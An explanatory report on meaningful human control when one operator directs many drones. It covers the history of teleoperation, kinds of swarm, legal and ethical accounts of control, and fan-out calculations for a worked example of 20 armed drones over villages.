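# Meaningful human control when one operator directs many autonomous machines

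## How one person comes to direct many machines

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground robot with nobody on board; the flying ones are usually called drones. For most of their history, each vehicle has needed at least one person to steer it remotely. Onboard computers can now do much of the steering, so one person can direct several vehicles, or dozens, at once.

It is harder to determine whether the operator still controls what the machines do, especially when they carry weapons or help choose targets. Lawyers, engineers and soldiers discuss this question in terms of meaningful human control, which means enough control for a person to understand, direct and stop what a machine does, and to be accountable for it.

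### From steering to supervising

Teleoperation means steering a machine continuously from a distance. *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* (Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova, 2013) takes its definition from the American engineer Thomas Sheridan, who wrote of "direct and continuous control". The machine follows the person's hand movements as quickly as the connection allows.

Teleoperation developed as a way to handle radioactive material. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, traces its modern form to the Argonne laboratory in the United States, where in the 1940s the engineer Goertz built mechanical arms that copied the movements of an operator standing outside a sealed cell. Motors later replaced the mechanical linkages, and closed-circuit television let the operator sit any distance away.

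Controlling a machine from a distance introduced latency, the delay between a command and its effect, or between an event and its display to the operator. Goodrich and colleagues note that even a small delay can make a steered machine swing from one overcorrection to the next. Laboratory experiments had shown the problem by 1965, and Surveyor, an early American craft on the Moon, then showed it on a real mission. Operators could cope by making a short move, stopping, and waiting for the picture to update, but this is slow and ties the person to one machine for as long as the job lasts.

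Supervisory control got around the delay in operating a machine remotely. The person sets goals, the machine carries them out by itself, and the person steps in when needed. In Sheridan's account, the person sends goals, constraints, plans and instructions for contingencies, and receives reports of progress and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. The machine makes fast corrections itself, so the delay doesn't affect them. Sheridan adds that this helped even over short distances, because a machine about to hit or drop something can react sooner than a distant person can.

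*Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a 1985 essay reprinted as Sheridan (2020), describes this development in six stages. A person first works with bare hands, then through displays and controls. In the third stage, a computer makes the display clearer and executes simple commands. In the fourth, it also gives advice and runs the task by itself for short periods. In the fifth, one computer near the person helps with planning and monitoring, while another on the distant machine does the work. In the sixth, one person supervises several such machines. This last stage follows almost directly from the fifth, because a supervisor can attend to one machine while the others run by themselves for a short time.

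The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) describes a continuum from direct control of every movement to nearly complete autonomy, and a 2016 handbook chapter, also titled *Telerobotics*, puts direct control at one extreme and supervisory control at the other. Few real systems sit at either extreme. An ordinary camera drone falls in between because it keeps itself level, may avoid obstacles and can fly home alone, while the pilot steers by the video. A supervisor of many drones may switch to steering one of them when something goes wrong, and the others must then operate without that person's supervision.

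Sheridan also asked what would be left for the human, and in 1985 answered that it would be planning, setting goals and teaching the machine, but warned that artificial intelligence researchers were already trying to automate the planning. The US military is now testing software that takes over part of it. The operator gives an instruction in plain English, and the software works out which vehicle does what.

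### Why armies and companies want fewer people per machine

According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes engineering and operations, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA described at least one operator per vehicle as normal practice for military drones. US civil rules go further and prohibit one person, without a waiver, from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time. *GURU* correctly calls this a regulatory constraint, not a technical limit, though the rule does reflect how much attention direct control takes.

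Armies are getting drones faster than they can train soldiers to fly them. Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the US Army had enough small one-way attack drones for every squad, but operator training lagged behind. Eleven months earlier, Seck's *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* (2025) reported that the Army was finding a limit to the number of uncrewed systems its units could handle.

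The Pentagon wants to increase the number of drones that one person can command. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, or DIU, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", which DIU (2026) describes as a layer of software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can execute. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) explains that a trained person must now constantly direct each drone in all but the most basic tasks, whereas the orchestrator should let a servicemember without special training command a whole group. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) gives the official reasons, which include reducing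 operators' workload and rapidly using cheap, expendable drones in large numbers. Those two aims conflict, because although software may well cut the work that each drone causes, the operator may be no less busy than before if the commander then sends up five times as many drones.

Companies want one person to direct many machines because it saves wages. If every aircraft needs its own pilot, a firm must pay another pilot for each aircraft it adds. Factories faced a similar problem decades ago. Sheridan noted in a 1985 essay that a person may have to stand by an industrial robot in case something goes wrong, which reduces the saving that the robot was bought for. Rescue services are short of time. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which presents a system for finding incidents such as house fires from the air, notes that extra drones shorten a search but multiply the work of the person in charge, since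 every drone needs a route and someone has to watch every video stream.

### Three arrangements that people call a swarm

Newspapers, manufacturers and officials use "swarm" for almost any group of drones. The word covers at least three arrangements that give the operator very different kinds of control.

In the simplest arrangement, one person steers several machines in turn, giving one drone a command and leaving it to hover or fly on while commanding the next. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023), a review of 55 articles, describes a 2014 experiment in which a redesigned control station let operators manage four drones successfully. The work was laborious because they still had to command each drone separately. Most control stations at the time served a single drone and showed its data on cockpit-like instruments. In this arrangement, the operator chooses every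 movement that matters, and the group's behavior is only the combined result of the commands given to each drone.

One person can direct a fleet of drones by planning their routes in advance. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) uses the example of a search. In principle, 10 identical drones can cover about 10 times the area that one covers in the same time, but only if their paths hardly overlap. Someone therefore has to assign each drone its own zone, and unless each has its own pilot, the drones must patrol without moment-to-moment supervision. The operator controls the plan, and the drones don't need to communicate with one another. If one crashes, its zone goes unsearched until the operator notices and sends a replacement.

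The third arrangement is a swarm in the strict sense, a group of machines that coordinate with one another without anyone commanding each one individually. Steane and colleagues cite a well-known set of principles under which each robot acts on its own, senses and communicates only locally, and cooperates with the others, while the group has no central controller and no robot has complete information. Taken literally, these principles leave no role for an operator. Other branches of the field keep one, and Saffre and colleagues suggest two ways to do it. The operator can fly one lead drone while the others arrange themselves around it, or mark a region on a digital map and let the group divide up the patrols and recharging. The operator can use both methods at once.

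The operator of a swarm controls a goal or a setting, and the resulting behaviour can be surprising. Saffre and colleagues give the example of two drones hovering 100 metres apart, under instructions to keep a distance of 50. Each can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared and cruises at 10 metres a second. They fly towards each other, reach the right distance at full speed, brake, and stop only 40 metres apart. They then back away, overshoot again, and keep swinging between 40 and 60 metres. If the operator tries to reduce the swing by halving the permitted acceleration, it widens to between 30 and 70 metres. Nobody ordered this movement, which follows from a rule that looks harmless for a single drone. A designer can correct the rule, but the operator has to know that such things happen to have much control over the swarm.

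From here on, "swarm" means only a group that coordinates itself. "Fleet" means several machines under one operator, whether or not they coordinate.

### In the loop and on the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons rely heavily on the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". The loop is the cycle in which a machine senses something, selects a response and acts. A person in the loop must make a decision before the machine acts. A person on the loop watches the cycle and can interrupt it. Someone who has lost track of the machine, or who has no way to intervene, is out of the loop.

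People move between these positions during a single shift. Steane and colleagues expect a swarm's supervisor to move from in the loop to on the loop and back as the task requires, and they warn that a long period on the loop raises the risk of falling out of the loop altogether. The usual causes are boredom, fatigue and complacency. Someone may then still be listed as the supervisor after they have stopped following events.

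The phrases are also hard to apply to a real system. In a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026, one leader drone and three followers struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the official video said that the leader identifies what to hit and the followers attack. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts may be true, for instance if the operator marked the tanks and the leader then had to find them again. By Auterion's description, a person was in the loop for the choice of target and, at best, on the loop for the attack itself. The narrator's account alone leaves the person's role unclear.

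Even a correct label leaves out most of what one would want to know. It doesn't specify how many machines the operator directs. An operator who studies the video for several minutes before approving one drone's action is in the loop, and so is an operator who approves each of 15 queued requests at a glance. The label also doesn't specify what the operator can see. Someone who is on the loop according to the manual may be watching live video from every drone, or a map of dots that stopped moving a while ago because the connection is poor. To address this second problem, the guidance for the orchestrator competition requires the software to show operators realistically what communications they have and what the machines are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

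### An example: 20 drones over a district of villages

Suppose one operator has 20 drones searching an area of villages for military vehicles. These vehicles share the roads with civilian traffic, so a drone's camera may pick out a lorry carrying soldiers or one carrying vegetables. Software on each drone reports anything that looks like a military vehicle, and the operator judges whether it is one.

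| Feature of the example | Value |
|---|---|
| Drones under one operator | 20 |
| Time a drone can be left alone | 180 seconds |
| Attention it then needs | 30 seconds |
| Reports of a possible target, per drone | one every 10 minutes on average |
| Time to judge one report | 25 seconds |
| Speed of the vehicles | 10 metres a second |

The figures are invented for illustration. A better autopilot would let the operator leave a drone alone for longer, and a crowded market day would bring more reports. The example also leaves open whether the operator steers the drones in turn, or the drones follow preplanned routes or coordinate with one another, because an operator with 20 drones can be in a very different position in each case.

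Three things limit this operator's control. The first is attention, since one person must divide their time among all the drones and their reports. The second is the means of command. An operator who notices a problem must still be able to tell one drone, or all 20, what to do, quickly and unambiguously. The third is the link that carries commands to the drones and brings back their video and status reports. If an enemy cuts it, the drones have only the instructions they already received.

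## What makes human control meaningful

Whether one person can control 20 drones depends partly on what counts as control. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on the United Kingdom's policy towards autonomous weapons. By May 2014 the phrase had become a major theme of the United Nations talks on such weapons.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, list Article 36's requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object came up as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

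*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, argues that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control. It adds that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control either. This second point causes most of the difficulty because it rules out the cheapest way to keep a human involved, which is to pay someone to press the button. Horowitz and Scharre describe the extreme case, in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on, but has no control over any of the shots.

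Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still have to work out what kind of control they want. Governments had not done so four years later, when Musco Eklund compared definitions from states and civil society in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), a study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The same elements recurred: control of the context, understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, accountability, and ethical considerations. The parties disagreed about what these require in practice, for instance whether an operator must always be able to cancel an operation. Musco Eklund concluded that the concept was too loosely defined to base a regulation on. Some governments avoid the phrase. According to HCSS's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*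 (2025), the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a UN expert group chose "human-machine interaction".

### What the person is there to do

Lawyers and ethicists want a human in control for three reasons. The person acts as a fail-safe, catching the machine's mistakes before they kill civilians. The person is also accountable, so a court has someone to punish for a war crime. Finally, the person is a moral agent, so a human rather than a program decides that another human may die.

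One person may manage some of these roles and fail at others. The first role an overworked operator fails at is fail-safe, because catching mistakes takes time. The log still lists the operator's name beside each approved strike, so the operator can be blamed even for harm that nobody was able to prevent.

Horowitz and Scharre identified three components of meaningful human control by asking what soldiers, pilots and naval crews have in common when they use weapons that almost everyone regards as being under control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control.

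The number of machines affects each component. An operator can't make a conscious decision about video they haven't watched, and information that is sufficient for one drone is of little use if it arrives from 20 at once. If a control station passed its tests before the mission with one operator and one drone, those tests don't show whether it works with one operator and 20 drones.

### Tracking and tracing

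Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define control without first asking who operates the machine. They start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an act only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees somebody injured in the street may recognise the reason to help but be unable to leave the house, so the process does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for controlling it.

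Under the condition they call tracking, the whole system, people and machines together, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They explain that if the lorry on the village road carries soldiers, the system should classify it as military, but if the lorry carried vegetables, the system should not. This must also hold on other roads and in other weather. They cite a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It sorted its pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

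The commander's reasons can change, as well as the facts. If the commander decides to spare a road because refugees have begun to use it, a system that tracks the commander's reasons will stop treating vehicles on that road as targets.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the programmers know that their software often mistakes farm lorries for military ones, but consider its use to be the army's responsibility. The commander accepts responsibility for its use, but believes the software is reliable. Between them they have all the relevant knowledge, but none of them satisfies the condition.

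Tracing can also lead back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but is responsible for having started to drink. Similarly, if 20 drones overwhelm an operator, responsibility for a wrong decision may trace back to the officer who assigned 20 drones to one person. It may also trace back to the operator, if they accepted the shift knowing they couldn't cope. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to, and that designers have a duty to make this check feasible.

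This account is more permissive about the number of machines than Horowitz and Scharre's. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator, so the two conditions don't require anyone to look at each drone. In principle, a fleet of 200 drones could meet them. Meeting them also doesn't mean that the fleet does good. A commander who knowingly sends out a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and gets the unlawful attack they wanted, has the weapon under control and is culpable because of that control.

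### The argument from divided attention

The worry about one person with many machines rests on three premises, from which a conclusion follows:

1. A person controls an action only if they understand what is happening, have time to consider it, and have the power to change or stop it.
2. One person has a limited amount of understanding, time and power to intervene.
3. Each additional machine takes a share of these.
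4. Therefore, beyond some number of machines, too little is left for each action, and the person controls it in name only.

Suppose that some of the 20 drones over the villages carry weapons and that one reports a lorry. The operator takes 25 seconds to work out whether soldiers are sitting under the tarpaulin, and in that time the lorry travels 250 metres, perhaps from an open road into a village. The decision then has to reach the drone in time. All three requirements seem necessary here. An operator who understands the scene perfectly can only watch if the link is lost. If the stop button works but the operator has no idea what the lorry carries, they are no better off than the person with the light bulb.

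If the drone told soldiers from farmers as reliably as a careful person, the operator could leave it alone and still have control as tracking defines it, because the system would respond to the right reasons. This is a fair argument against requiring intervention when the facts are easy to sense, such as whether an object in the sky is an incoming missile. It is weaker over the villages. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2018, when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that robots could not make such distinctions on a modern battlefield, but what lies under a tarpaulin may not be visible from the air to a person or a machine.

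The limit on time is the easiest to demonstrate. If one operator directs 20 drones that each send a report every 10 minutes, two reports arrive every minute. The operator takes 25 seconds to judge each report, which leaves 10 seconds of every minute for looking after the drones themselves. Each drone needs 30 seconds of attention at a time, so one round of all 20 takes an hour, but none of them can safely be left for more than three minutes.

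Understanding and power are only partly divided among the machines. An operator who has learned how one type of drone behaves knows this for all 20, provided that they are the same type. But the operator still has to understand each scene separately, since knowing what one lorry carries doesn't help with the next. A single command can recall the whole fleet, but somebody has to notice a mistake first, and an operator will be reluctant to recall all 20 drones because of a mistake by one.

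An operator's understanding of a swarm may decline faster than it would if adding machines only divided the operator's attention. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, explains that the number of possible interactions, within the swarm and with its surroundings, grows exponentially as machines are added. Operators struggle to form an accurate picture of the swarm's state, partly because its visible shape doesn't always indicate how well it is performing. Most swarms that Verbruggen could draw on had flown only in simulations or laboratories, so this evidence concerns a less mature technology than today's, but improving the machines doesn't remove the difficulty of following many interacting parts.

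The operator's burden depends on how many decisions the machines generate, not just on how many machines there are. Twenty drones over an empty sea may generate one decision a day, while two over a crowded market could generate far more. Over the villages, better software that halved the number of reports would give the operator 35 free seconds a minute instead of 10. But the operator would never see the vehicles that the software filtered out, and would have no control over the decision to ignore them.

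Beyond some number of machines, the operator's control becomes nominal, but that number depends on the task, the surroundings and the software. In the example, handling reports from 24 drones would take all of the operator's time. With 40, the operator would have 15 seconds for each judgement, which needs 25, and would either fall behind or start to guess.

One way to recognise nominal control is to apply the tracking test to the operator and ask whether they would have refused had the lorry carried vegetables. If 15 seconds are only enough to see that it is a lorry, they would not have refused, and their approval is not a real check. Workload figures alone can't settle whether control is nominal. *GURU* reports that one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds in field studies for DARPA, but that the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. This suggests that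 the person was under strain, but it doesn't show which judgements suffered, or whether any did.

### Each machine, each attack or the whole operation

An operator directing many machines can lose control of their individual actions. How much this matters depends on what a person is supposed to control.

If meaningful control requires a person to control each machine, almost any large fleet fails, including one that only maps floods. This seems too strict. In an article for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2015) argued that as a swarm grows, human control has to shift from its individual members to the swarm as a whole. That describes what is practical but leaves open whether control of the whole is enough once the swarm starts to use force. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, still called effective and responsible human involvement over swarms a "nascent area of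 research".

Article 36 asked for human control at a middle level, over each individual attack. Roff and Moyes defend this on legal grounds. The laws of war oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians, and this obligation falls on people. They infer that a person must apply legal judgement to each attack, at the tactical level, and that a general's approval of the campaign is not enough. On this view, an autonomous weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

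The operator of the 20 drones may pass this test. Most reported vehicles will turn out to be harmless, and the operator might give each proposed attack proper consideration while neglecting much else. This depends on how quickly the reports come in and what happens to the unattended drones.

This standard is difficult to apply because nobody has firmly defined what counts as a single attack. Suppose the operator approves a strike on five military lorries in convoy, and two then turn off towards different villages. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several targets, but argues that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". The two lorries now have different people around them, so by this criterion they need a new decision.

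An army could avoid the problem by defining the attack more broadly, for example as the destruction of all military vehicles in the district before sunset. A single approval would then cover everything, and the operator would pass the test using the same drones and knowing no more about what each lorry carries. Roff and Moyes warn that autonomous weapons will encourage armies to stretch the definition of an attack in this way, and they want the requirement of human control to counteract it.

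If meaningful control is judged over the whole operation, the number of machines hardly matters. A commander who chooses the district, the hours and the permitted targets controls those choices equally well with 20 drones or 200. Horowitz and Scharre show that armies already divide control among people at different levels. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the raid, and each soldier decides within a fraction of a second whether to fire. All these decisions are significant, but the example does not settle which one must meet the standard of meaningful human control.

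The same operator flying the same machines can therefore fail, possibly pass or easily pass, depending on which level of control is required. For unarmed searching, control of the operation seems sufficient, because missing a lorry makes the search less effective but seldom causes serious harm. When a machine may kill, the case for control over each attack is stronger, because whether a strike is lawful depends on the facts at that place and time.

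### Does the standard ask too much?

Horowitz and Scharre object that some definitions of meaningful control would outlaw weapons that armies have used for centuries. Their main example comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group that in 2014 demanded "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means to suspend an attack rapidly. People who fired catapults had no such awareness and could not stop a stone in flight. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has only seconds to decide, depends entirely on sensors and computers, and then lets a computer guide the missile. At least 30 countries have systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person pressing a button for each one. A definition that excludes all of these weapons does not identify what is new about autonomous ones.

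No operator can have "full" awareness, so the "adequate" information that Article 36 asked for is a better standard. But the fact that people used older weapons with limited information doesn't excuse every new weapon. A gun crew may know little about the place where its shell will land, but it chose that place, and the shell doesn't select another target in flight. A drone that searches for an hour after launch selects its target using facts that nobody had when it took off, so the crew's judgement may be out of date by then. The drone therefore needs a safeguard that the shell didn't, either a person who can still stop it or tight limits on where and for how long it may search.

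Another difference comes from the number of machines. Horowitz and Scharre themselves point out that a faulty autonomous weapon could select and attack a large number of wrong targets. If 20 drones run the same software, a fault in how it recognises lorries affects all of them, whereas 20 gun crews, who also make mistakes, are less likely to make the same one at the same time.

### Is the operator the wrong person to look at?

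An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, starts with an imagined strike. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. It sends its operators a request to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants.

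The Modern War Institute essay argues that many people besides the operator made decisions that led to the strike, so the question most people would ask, whether the operator had meaningful control, is the wrong one. Designers had built the system and set the boundaries of its behaviour. A planner had authorised its use in that area and allowed it to strike in remote places. The essay divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement, and finds opportunities for human control in each. It also challenges Article 36 directly, arguing that requiring a person to approve every attack would ensure control but sacrifice the speed for which armies want autonomous weapons.

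Verbruggen's comparison of two American air-defence systems supports the point about design. Commanders of the naval Aegis system write their own rules for how it may operate before each mission, whereas operators of the land-based Patriot choose from modes that its designers programmed. On one reading, Aegis carries out the intentions of the mission's commander, and Patriot those of its designers and testers. Two operators can therefore both appear to be in charge but have very different amounts of influence.

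The scenario supports the essay in one respect. The operator didn't make the decisive mistake, which was to build a drone that treats silence as permission. A smaller fleet wouldn't have helped either, because the operator had only one drone to think about. In the village example, a judgement takes 25 seconds, so an operator with 15 seconds would also have run out of time, even with a single drone. An operator can therefore lose control by having too little time for one machine, as well as by dividing attention among many.

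Earlier decisions can't fully replace later ones, however. The planner allowed strikes in remote areas, presumably because few civilians live there. This reasoning stopped applying as the vehicle approached houses, and someone had to account for this before the drone fired. Planning works best where little is likely to change, as in a desert or on the open sea. Over inhabited villages, it can reduce the number of decisions that reach the operator, for example by forbidding all strikes near houses, but the operator still needs time and information for each remaining decision.

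Spreading control across so many people also carries a risk. The programmers may rely on the commander's judgement while the commander relies on the programmers' tests, in which case nobody meets the tracing condition. The Modern War Institute essay does not claim that the three stages add up to meaningful control. It also expresses doubt that supervision alone is enough, especially when one person has to watch more than one system.

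### What operators can see, contest and override

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, moves the discussion from war to disaster response. The study is part of a Dutch project developing drone swarms for soldiers and rescue workers. It is a selective review of earlier research with no new experiment, so it is more reliable on how control fails than on how often. Longo concludes that whether a human in the loop has meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the system presents uncertainty, whether they can contest and override its output, and how their organisation later judges their decisions.

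On this account, nobody has to direct every drone's movements. A swarm may navigate, map and search by itself, while people control the mission's purpose and boundaries, morally significant classifications, and when to intervene. In a rescue, the swarm might find the casualties and a person would decide whom to help first.

The quality of that decision depends on the information the operator sees. The Modern War Institute essay notes that an operator may react differently to a 95 percent chance that a target is hostile than to a 5 percent chance that it isn't, although the two figures mean the same thing. Longo describes a more serious problem in remote triage, where drones help determine which casualties need help most urgently. One system for measuring heart rate from a drone had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin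 tone affected the results. If the control station condenses all this into a category and a single confidence score, the operator sees a recommendation to approve and very little of the uncertainty behind it.

An override button does not solve this, because the operator needs a reason to press it. Longo therefore wants operators to be able to contest a recommendation, which means challenging an unreliable reading or missing evidence as well as rejecting the result. Contesting takes time, so the argument from divided attention applies too. An operator with one doubtful casualty report can ask for a second pass by the drone, but an operator with 15 in the queue will be tempted to accept the score.

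Some engineers hope to relieve operators by measuring their brain activity, heart rate or eye movements and handing tasks to the swarm when an operator seems overloaded. This could prevent some mistakes. But Longo warns that operators may not understand why the swarm has taken over, and may lose practice in the difficult judgements for which they remain responsible.

When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the person nearest the machine, even if the cause lies elsewhere in the organisation. Researchers call this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ordinary record-keeping can contribute to this misplaced blame. If a log shows only that an operator approved a category, the decision looks like a free choice, even if the screen left out relevant information. Longo recommends that the log also record the reasons available to the operator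 at the time, so that investigators can tell a careless decision from one that nobody in that position could have made well.

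## How many machines one person can attend to

To judge whether an operator could have decided better, an investigator has to know how much time the operator had for each machine. Robotics researchers estimate this by calculating fan-out, the number of machines one person can run at once with acceptable performance. To calculate it, they need to know how long a machine can work without the operator and how long it keeps the operator busy when it needs help.

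### Seven drones, if nothing has to wait

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe how an unattended robot works well for a while, then performs worse as it drifts off course or stops at an obstacle. The researcher chooses a minimum acceptable level of performance. Neglect time is how long the robot stays above that level by itself. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up, including the time spent working out what is wrong and entering a command.

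Each drone over the villages can fly alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. It therefore takes up 30 of every 210 seconds, or a seventh of the operator's time, and seven drones take up all of it. In general:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

For the villages, this gives 180 ÷ 30 + 1 = 7 drones. The formula adds 1 because the operator attends to one drone while the other six fly alone.

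An operator who served 20 drones in turn would need 10 minutes for each round. Each drone would fly unattended for 570 seconds per round and would be below the acceptable level for 390 of those seconds.

Even seven drones are too many if the same person also judges the reports of possible targets. Judging each drone's reports takes 25 seconds every 10 minutes, or about 4 percent of the operator's time. The drone itself takes another 14 percent, so one person can handle only five drones.

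### Four drones, once waiting counts

The formula also does not account for delay. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that a drone in trouble often has to wait, either because the operator is busy with another drone and a queue forms, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention.

If three drones need help at the same moment, the operator helps the first immediately, the second after 30 seconds and the third after 60, so the average wait is 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula, which gives 180 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 4 drones.

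The operator may be working on one drone while another waits, so this isn't a strict account of the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell count the wait because the drone is already performing below the acceptable level, and they present the result as a more cautious upper limit. Capping the operator's workload gives about the same number. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance declined significantly once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Not counting the reports, the village operator would be busy all the time with seven drones, 71 percent of the time with five, and 57 percent with four.

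Cummings and Mitchell measured real waits by having 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened. Queues added an average of 35 seconds of waiting, while needs that the operator hadn't noticed added 264 seconds. Typically, the operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a dangerous area. Including all the waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could control by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the planning software.

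People struggled most with software that predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version of the software, so this comparison is weak. The finding about unnoticed needs is firmer, because they accounted for most of the waiting in both the easier sessions (63 percent) and the harder ones (72 percent).

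### What would have to change for 20 drones

Faster controls alone would not be enough. If drones never had to wait, the operator could run 20 of them by cutting the attention each needs from 30 seconds to 9.5. But if drones still wait 30 seconds on average, even instant commands would allow only 180 ÷ 30 + 1 = 7 drones.

With 30 seconds of waiting and 30 of interaction, 20 drones require a neglect time of 1,140 seconds, so each would have to manage by itself for 19 minutes instead of three. Looking after them would then take half of the operator's time. If the operator is to be busy less than 70 percent of the time, about 12 seconds of every minute remain for reports, enough to judge about one report every two minutes. The 20 drones send four in that time, so either software would have to filter out three quarters of them, with some loss of control, or another person would have to judge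 them.

Commanding the whole group at once might also help, because the work involved need not grow with the number of drones. But it doesn't shorten the time an operator needs to find out what a particular lorry is carrying.

Extending neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can do it just by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to run into trouble, but the robot then gets less done. A smarter robot may need such elaborate instructions that the operator saves no time. People also don't always leave a robot alone for as long as they could. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood compared their estimates of neglect time with videos of people at work and found that the estimates were consistently too high. Users who saw a robot heading for a dead end redirected it early, and those who didn't trust a robot to get around small obstacles gave it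 shorter trips.

### Where the formula breaks down

A person's fan-out can vary greatly between tasks. Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. With robots that stopped at every obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 robots active. With robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, they kept 5.1 active, or 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. When a smaller display forced people to scroll around the maze, they kept 4.0 of the planning robots active instead of 5.1. We can infer little about the villages from a number measured in one of these mazes, or from the 100 robots that one person supervised in the DARPA trials.

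Averages are also misleading when several machines need attention at once. Strong wind may push seven drones off course in the same minute. If each takes 30 seconds to correct, the last one waits three minutes. The operator could have easily handled the same seven problems if they had been spread over an hour.

Switching to another drone also takes time, because the operator has to remember or rediscover where it is, what it was doing and what is around it. Someone who steers by a forward-facing camera, for instance, can't see what is beside or behind the robot and has to search again after every switch. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this switching time sets the upper limit on fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Switching is harder if the robots are of different types, because the operator must also recall what each type can do. In a larger fleet, deciding which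 machine to help next takes longer too. Interaction time therefore grows with the number of machines, and a designer who measures it with one drone and applies the result to 20 will underestimate it.

The most serious problem for human control is that somebody chooses what counts as "acceptable" performance, and a lower threshold raises fan-out without any improvement in the drones or the operator. If the army decided that a drone could go without attention for six minutes instead of three, the basic formula would give 360 ÷ 30 + 1 = 13 drones. The threshold may also concern something other than harm. If acceptable performance means that a drone stays on its route and searches its area, a drone that mistakes a farmer's lorry for a military one is performing acceptably.

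In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This arrangement, called management by exception, can raise fan-out because each drone needs less of the operator's attention. But if the operator lets every strike go ahead without checking, interaction time is shorter still, and the formula gives an even higher fan-out. A useful calculation of fan-out for armed drones would have to include the time needed to check a target properly, whether or not operators take that time.

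### Measuring how hard the operator is working

Workload is the share of a person's mental, sensory and physical capacity that a task takes up. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by asking people about it, giving them additional work or taking physiological measurements.

The NASA Task Load Index, a common questionnaire, asks people afterwards how demanding a task was. Pilots also use the Bedford scale, on which they reach a score from 1 to 10 by answering yes-or-no questions about their spare capacity. An indirect method is to give operators a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and see how much of it they complete. Olsen and Goodrich recommend this for comparing control stations, because a station that demands less attention should leave people more time for the second task.

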